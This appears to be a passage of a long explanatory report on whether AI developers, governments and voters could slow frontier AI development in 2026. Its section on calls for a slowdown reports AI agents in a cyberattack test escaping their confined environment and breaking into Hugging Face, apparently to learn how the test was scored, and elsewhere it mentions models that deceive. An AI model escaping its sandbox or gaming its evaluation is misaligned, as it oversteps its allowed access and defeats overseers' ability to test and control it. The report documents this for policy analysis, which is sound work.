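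Developers can also keep much of the revenue from AI. A power company can't easily charge for some of the biggest benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air and a more stable climate. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that giving up nuclear power shows strong resistance to temptation, since the companies that did so would not have received all of those benefits themselves. An AI company that stopped building more advanced AI would lose customers and revenue to its competitors.

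Limits on use may also slow the development of AI less than they slowed the development of reactors. Reactor manufacturers learned mostly by building plants for customers, so losing customers meant losing experience. AI developers can train and test a new model, and use it in their own research, without releasing it. They would still lose revenue and learn less about how the model performs in ordinary use. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much this would hold them back.

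A country that turned against AI after a disaster could plausibly stay out of its development for decades, as Italy did with nuclear power. But these cases give little reason to think that harm would make every capable country stop developing AI at the same time, and the harm from existing AI has been far less dramatic than Chernobyl. It is more likely that development would slow and different countries would lead it. In nuclear power, for example, 94 percent of the reactors whose construction began in the past decade were Chinese or Russian designs.

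Partial restraint reduces the danger more with nuclear power than with superintelligence, because the danger from nuclear power grows with the number of reactors. If half the world's countries refuse to build them, fewer reactors can melt down. But a single superintelligence might endanger everyone, including people in countries that refused to build one.

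## Whether alarmed researchers and companies stop

The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were few enough to stop by agreeing among themselves. The people who build frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, are also few, and in 2026 many of them said publicly that the work was becoming dangerous. If they no longer wanted to continue, they would stop without being forced.

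### Two earlier refusals

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew its contract and pledged not to build AI for weapons. Other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. The employees had won a limit on how one company used AI, but Google's researchers kept making AI more capable throughout.

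In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but few of them ran a laboratory, and no leading developer announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a rival AI company, xAI, a few months later.

### The calls for a slowdown

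In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, could attack computer systems. The agents escaped their confined environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California later sued the company over it.

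In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In late July, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up, according to the same article.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He had worked first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he had thought was more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

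Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
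2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not by itself slow anything. The second step would limit speed, but it depends on other companies. Amodei also wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability. He thought coordination could achieve this without companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

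Amodei did not support the pause proposed in 2023. He thinks it made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers could now use extra time well. On this view, a slowdown becomes worthwhile only once AI is fairly dangerous, which leaves less time to arrange one.

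### Agreement and division

Altman and Musk said they agreed with Amodei. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace automated AI development, but President Trump dismissed the fears as exaggerated.

The executives had not agreed to stop. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Altman expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, supported international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown.

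Even the companies that favoured a slowdown had reasons to wait for one another. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that any of them could in theory slow down at any time, but competition had driven much of their progress. Their position resembles Grace's mixed game, in which each player does best to copy the other. A player in that game gives up little by publicly calling for restraint. The call may reassure the other player, but only holding back shows that it was sincere.

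Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing AI development. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone could help the leading company stay ahead. Amodei could be sincere and still find a slowdown easier to propose because Anthropic was in the lead.

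### Leaving, staying and doubting

In October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an appeal for people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had already quit, calling the company's culture "broken".

Others with similar fears stayed. In the discussion of Soares's essay, Evan Hubinger had predicted that a warning incident would matter mainly by changing what AI companies did. He was now leading research at Anthropic on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In September he quoted Amodei's warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

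Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November raised $81 billion, more than any before it. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters that day. Coxon spoke to the protesters, who wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors, known as recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

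The doubts had also spread among people still working at the companies. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models were difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

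The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small fraction of the staff, so we can't tell from the report how common the wish to stop was. It does show that some of the people who build frontier models were in the situation Chalmers described, able to build more intelligent machines but no longer wanting to. They had not persuaded their employers to stop, and several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

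One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but a company could still use the models to design their successors, so withholding a model from customers matters much less to Chalmers's argument than declining to train it. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company.

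### What the companies released

The companies kept releasing more capable models during the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's essay. The research group Epoch AI gave Fable a score of 174 on an index that combines many tests of ability, beating the previous record of 169, held by an OpenAI model. By 17 November, Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks.

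The record on that index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain from Fable 5.2 represents a little over four months of progress at that rate. The release shows that Amodei's call for a slowdown had not yet slowed progress in the models reaching the public. He may still have been sincere, because Anthropic may have done much of the work before he made the call.

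The Chinese developer Moonshot tried a different kind of restraint by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent. In early December, the new model led all open-weight models on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

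Moonshot had accepted a weaker product in one respect to make misuse harder, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor and more capable in general. A developer can sincerely want to avoid a particular harm and still build more capable AI, because it can often remove some of the dangerous ability while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

### What they held back

Anthropic did hold some things back. Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026) reports that in October Amodei answered a critic who doubted the company's commitment to safety by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt it commercially. One was to delay the general release of its Mythos models from February, when the company first had them, until June, when it had stronger protections against their use in cyberattacks. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic a large part of a lead of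 several months.

In October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, eight months after Anthropic first had the ability. The four-month delay gave defenders time to prepare, but it could not keep the ability from spreading.

A larger step came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and described Anthropic's voluntary measures. ABC News (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced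 models.

Amodei also announced a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. He suggested that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days. The main steps varied in how directly they affected the development of new models:

| Anthropic's step | Size | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
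| Holding back Mythos models in early 2026 | About four months | Use by selected partners in cyber defence |
| Delaying the next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Use and sale of existing models |
| Waiting before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days | Research with earlier models |
| Moving staff from building models to safety and security | More than 100, after dozens earlier | Work by the remaining staff |

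The delay to pretraining matters most here because it postpones a more capable model, instead of only restricting who may use one. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead.

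Six weeks is a short time at the current pace of progress. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, a third of what Fable 5.2 added in one release. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that pace continued, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make about as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace.

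The effect of the waiting period depends on how often a company trains a new frontier model. If each model takes 60 days and nobody can start on the next one until the wait is over, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days and reduce the pace by about 19 percent. A 60-day wait would halve the pace, and a 90-day wait would cut it by 60 percent. The real reductions would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

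Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. A single day's price can move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence that investors won't punish every company that slows down. They may have thought a short delay would prevent an expensive accident, and they might react differently to a delay of several years.

After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some model work and delayed a release. In September it said it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety efforts. In November it told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

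### Proposals for a common limit

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error *L* in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. A lower loss generally means a more capable model. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The limit would then drop, with a new safety milestone.

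This would be a capability limit designed to be lifted in stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published his company's figures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could therefore respect a limit on loss and keep making its models more capable in that stage.

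Kaplan's and Pachocki's charts also show that their companies' private work was ahead of what they sold. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, so Anthropic was delaying its next model while it already had one stronger than any it had released. Pachocki's chart included an unreleased OpenAI model, also from November.

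Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a company had slowed down. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. If several companies published such figures, outsiders might be able to detect a slowdown before it showed in released models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that even public models are getting better at the skills AI research needs,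 and that these skills are getting harder to measure.

Some critics think the companies' plans are far from enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

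Amodei still thinks that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds to the third reason that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This fits Barnett's view that developers could stop if the evidence changed their minds. But Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change his mind, so it is hard to know how much the promise restrains him.

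### Whether quitting slows the work

A researcher who resigns may do little to slow development, because the company can hire someone else. Her departure may even make the company less careful. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 are cautious, and 100 of the cautious ones leave. It hires 100 replacements who are 90 percent as productive, but only 10 of them are cautious, because cautious people now avoid the company. In this invented example, the company loses 1 percent of its output, while the cautious share of its researchers falls from 30 to 21 percent. Someone who fears AI might therefore decide to stay.

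Departures matter more if the people who leave are hard to replace. Few people know how to train the largest models, so losing even a handful could delay a project disproportionately. This gives them bargaining power, as it did Hollywood's writers, and like the writers they may lose it to AI. If AI is responsible for much of Anthropic's increase in speed, the company will depend less and less on any particular researcher.

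Job candidates can influence companies too. Amodei says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If enough skilled candidates refused to work anywhere still training larger models, companies might compete for them by holding back.

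So far, this competition has also helped Anthropic build more capable AI. Amodei admits that his approach works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers even the best current practices badly inadequate, so he thinks improving them isn't worth a race to superintelligence.

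If Anthropic moved 100 researchers from building models to safety work, it would take as much labour out of building as if they had resigned, but it would keep their skills and caution. This would not slow building if the company hired replacements for their old jobs, and some safety research also makes models more useful to customers.

Resigning can matter more as testimony. Coxon had worked at both companies, so people could not easily dismiss him as an outsider who misunderstood the technology. His warning came four days before Amodei's essay, and news reports linked the two. He is unlikely to have changed the executives' position on his own, since Anthropic and Altman had both discussed slowing down before he left, but he probably made it harder for them to keep the matter quiet.

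Former employees' testimony also goes out of date. Someone who left in September can't describe a model that Anthropic trained in November. The people who spoke to Mills could, because they had stayed, but they had to remain anonymous, so nobody could question them in public. A movement to slow AI might need testimony both from people who have left and from people who have stayed.

### What alarmed them

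In 2018, Google's employees objected to a specific use of AI, and Google could satisfy them by giving up that use. The 2023 letter warned of both present and future dangers, including propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might one day replace humans. By 2026, the people calling for a slowdown mostly feared losing control of more capable AI.

Coxon feared human extinction. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them. Amodei mentions economic disruption among the risks of AI, but he says he was convinced to slow down by the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development and by the break-in at Hugging Face.

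The break-in is the best evidence in this sequence that an event caused by existing AI can make builders more reluctant. But Amodei says it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He was alarmed by what it implied, and worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thinks every frontier company should act as if the break-in had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

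Amodei saw the incident as a warning about stronger systems, so better security at Hugging Face would not have been enough to reassure him, whereas someone whose medical records had leaked might be satisfied once her hospital protected them properly. This may explain why an event with few victims moved AI executives toward limits on AI's capabilities, while years of privacy complaints had mostly produced limits on its use.

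Their fear is close to the fear of an intelligence explosion that Chalmers had in mind, and it has led them to accept delays of weeks or months. Anthropic says the November postponement was not a response to any particular incident. If it decides in January to delay the training run again, although nothing new has gone wrong, that will be stronger evidence that fear of future AI can restrain a leading developer.

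## Whether governments turn alarm into binding limits

Anthropic can end its training delay whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to copy it. A law could bind every developer in a country, including those that see no danger. Chalmers called this kind of obstacle active prevention.

Many laws about AI limit only its use, so they would not prevent anyone from building it. Governments can also limit AI's capability directly, or limit the chips, electricity and buildings that developers need, as a town does when it refuses a data centre.

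### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would set a capability limit in the United States by permanently forbidding anyone to build or deploy superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, or any that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power and then do so.

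The first definition covers much weaker machines than Chalmers's does. The bill would ban a machine that was only slightly better than people at most tasks, which in his terms is AI+ at most, so it would stop the progression he describes well before the last step. The sponsors' summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further and covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Under either wording, courts would have to decide whose performance counts as human and how many domains are enough.

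The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (single calculations). This threshold is about 17 times the training computation of Hoffmann and colleagues' model Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations by the usual estimate of six per parameter for each token. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

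The pause has no fixed length, so it would depend heavily on whoever appointed the department's staff. An administration that disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and write lenient rules.

A threshold based on computing power also weakens with time. The legal research group LawAI warns that such thresholds may become obsolete as algorithms and chips improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in about 15 months, and soon afterwards a developer could achieve it without crossing the bill's threshold. The department would have to keep lowering the threshold or rely on tests of what a system can do.

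The bill includes such tests. Casar told reporters that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Amodei says today's models can deceive, so officials who applied the ban literally might have to prohibit models already on sale, while a loose application might restrict very little.

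People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves them.

Some of the people the bill would restrict support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the bill. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that more capable AI could speed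 up medical research and lower families' costs (ITIF, 2026). Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI, so he and Castro disagree mainly about whether those breakthroughs need the most powerful systems.

Sanders wants the ban because he fears that a machine smarter than people could act independently of human control and cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Common Dreams reports that he and Casar announced the bill after a run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. Existing AI therefore influenced when they acted, but they want to prevent a harm that hasn't happened yet. Sanders has separate proposals for the economic harms, including a public wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

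### What Congress might pass

The bill had not become law by early December. Cappelletti wrote in September that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Senators from both parties had been negotiating a safety bill, but the talks stalled before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a weak one about AI's effect on electricity bills.

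Bills lapse when a new Congress convenes, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce theirs in January. Their allies will be stronger by then, since Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate. Sen. Hickenlooper wrote in a letter to the two candidates for Senate majority leader that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

That would not be enough to impose a ban on an unwilling president. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all vote. Even if all 56 Democrats agreed, they would need 4 Republicans to pass a bill and 11 to override a veto. President Trump's term runs until January 2029.

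Democrats don't all want a ban either. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates for leader, proposes to require independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026). A company could pass every evaluation and then train a stronger model. Evaluation would limit capability only if a company that failed had to stop.

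Hickenlooper's letter comes closer to a capability limit. It mentions young people who can't find first jobs, families worried about energy bills and farmers worried about water, along with experts' warnings of catastrophe. Among many other measures, he asks the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would directly target the process Good described, in which machines design better machines. Hickenlooper justifies it by the danger of losing control, not by jobs, bills or water. Present harms may still help it pass, because they give senators more voters to please.

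### Trump's refusal

Trump opposes an AI slowdown, saying that the feared disasters won't happen and that he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, he told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said guardrails were possible but complained that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen. The next day he called the warnings a hoax. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

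Trump's argument about China depends on his dismissal of the danger. If superintelligence will do what its owner wants, whichever country builds it first may gain an enormous advantage. If nobody can control it, the winner suffers along with everyone else, and the contest is what Grace calls a suicide race. The cadets and staff at West Point also thought the government would not hold back, but they accepted that an American AI+ would be risky. A convincing demonstration of the danger would therefore weaken Trump's simpler argument more than theirs.

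China and the United States share only some of the dangers of AI. Escaped agents that disabled much of the internet would hurt both countries, and so would a pandemic that someone started with AI's help. But a Chinese AI that helped China win a war would be a disaster only for China's opponents. An American president could therefore believe that both countries would lose from uncontrolled AI and still fear a Chinese AI that worked exactly as China intended. The shared dangers give both countries a reason to want a joint limit, but each would still need some other way to know whether the other was keeping to it.

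Trump also says that the United States leads China "by a lot". If so, the country could slow down for a while and stay ahead. Amodei, who puts the lead at no more than six to twelve months, has more reason to worry about losing it but wants to slow down anyway. Their disagreement therefore comes more from their estimates of the danger than from the size of the lead.

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei of seeking rules that would hold back newer competitors. Trump made nearly the opposite objection, that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. Sacks also argued that any company frightened by its own models could slow down without permission. A company acting alone could, but competitors that agreed to slow down together might break antitrust law, so Amodei asked Washington for a waiver. A government that wanted no new restrictions could still help by granting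 one.

The administration has been willing to stop frontier models for other reasons. In June 2026 it banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. It used export-control law because the country had no AI-specific safety law. The same month, Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary for companies.

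An export control restricts who may receive a technology, so it does not by itself stop a company from training something better. But the episode shows that an American president can act against a leading developer without waiting for Congress. A president who shared Sanders's fears would probably try to use the same power more broadly, though the courts might not allow it.

### What state laws require

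American states have passed laws for the largest AI developers while Congress has argued. The details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and, for the Illinois audits, from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026):

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
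| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's plan for finding and handling the dangers of its models. Publishing one does not limit how capable those models can be. Suppose a developer publishes its framework, trains a model far more capable than any before it, briefly loses control of the model and reports this to New York the next day. The developer has met its duties to publish and report, and it can start training the next model.

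New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that maximum is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any developer it covers. The fine might persuade a company to file a report on time, but not to give up a model it expected to earn billions.

These laws could still lead to stronger ones. A legislator who wants a capability limit needs to know what has gone wrong and how close it came to disaster, and companies have reasons not to disclose this. Illinois's auditors may also find that a company ignored its own plan. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, which suggests states are still adding to their powers.

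Congress could also take those powers away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft law that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Such a law could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now, even though its supporters could truthfully say they had regulated AI.

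### California's case against OpenAI

California was reacting to something existing AI did when it sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

A court could make OpenAI pay damages or order it to improve its safeguards. Neither would limit the capability of its next model, unless the court forbade training until the safeguards were good enough. The threat of paying for future accidents might do more to limit capability. Sacks himself pointed out that a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to enormous product-liability claims.

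Suppose delaying a model would cost a company $5 billion, and releasing it now adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster for which the company would be liable. A company that cared only about money would delay if it expected to pay more than $500 billion for the disaster. If the added chance were 10 percent, the threshold would be $50 billion. Liability therefore deters such a company only when the likely damages are huge or the accident is fairly probable.

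Liability is also least effective at deterring the worst disasters. A company can't pay more than it is worth, so its shareholders lose no more from a disaster that does ten times that much damage than from one that just bankrupts the company, and nobody could sue if everyone died. California's case could make developers more careful about break-ins but have little effect on whether they risk human extinction.

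### The United Nations and the talks with China

On the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on AI, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

The United Nations has little power to overrule him. General Assembly resolutions don't generally bind countries. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The UN could help negotiate a treaty or host inspectors, but the two countries that matter most would have to agree to be bound.

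The United States and China took some small steps after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't prevent the accident.

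Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

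Bessent described a limit on use, and only for armed forces. Neither country agreed to restrict the training of more capable models or to let the other inspect its data centres. China's phrase could support a limit on capability, since nobody can promise to control a machine that outwits everyone. It could equally support building increasingly capable systems and better ways to control them, which is roughly what the American companies say they want.

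Still, both governments were willing to hold talks on the dangers, and both publicly accepted that humans should stay in control of at least some uses of AI. This weakens the argument that restraint is pointless because China would never consider it. Representative Ro Khanna wants the two countries to go further and agree on "basic inspections and safety standards".

Sanders compares the problem to the nuclear treaties between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1987 they signed one that abolished all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side inspect the other's sites. The two countries deeply distrusted each other, so a binding limit does not require trust. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. A limit on AI that also lasted about three decades would still be far shorter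 than the centuries that Chalmers's conclusion allows. Training runs would also be harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors could count and watch being destroyed.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), citing CNBC's count, reports that voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the measures. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

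This is the clearest case so far of present harms blocking something that AI developers need. Each town acted on a local grievance, as Milwaukee's residents did over facial recognition, but the towns' refusals restrict the supply of computing power. The voters could also act without persuading a company or a president.

Nobody can say exactly how much construction these measures stopped, because they restrict it in different ways and some may not have affected a project that was about to begin. A rough estimate can start from the industry's expected growth. The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). In November the International Energy Agency projected that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the increase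 (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026). That implies about 386 extra terawatt-hours a year for AI, or a continuous draw of 44 gigawatts.

How much the votes removed depends on how many projects they stopped, how large those projects were and how many moved elsewhere. None of these is known, so the table uses three sets of guesses. The largest project size is that of Colossus 2, the world's largest operating AI data centre in September according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

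| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects stopped | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Average size | 100 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| Capacity refused | 1 gigawatt | 6 gigawatts | 38 gigawatts |
| Share that moves elsewhere | 90 percent | 75 percent | 50 percent |
| Capacity lost | 0.1 gigawatts | 1.5 gigawatts | 19 gigawatts |
| Share of AI's expected growth to 2030 | 0.2 percent | 3 percent | 43 percent |

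The high guess is unrealistic because it would require every town to have turned down a data centre as big as the largest in the world. The middle guess seems more plausible, and under it the votes removed a few percent of the expected growth. The share of American construction removed would be larger, because all the votes were in the United States. If half the world's new AI capacity were American, the 3 percent would become about 7.

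Losing that much capacity would cause a short delay. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If 3 percent fewer chips were put to use, the industry would be about two weeks behind. Even the high guess would mean a delay of only about seven months.

Other shortages may reduce the effect further. The International Energy Agency says that delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of memory, chip packaging and power equipment already limit growth. If developers have more sites than chips to fill them, losing a site makes little difference to them. The agency expects that some planned projects, including some in Texas and Northern Virginia, will never be built because local grids can't support them.

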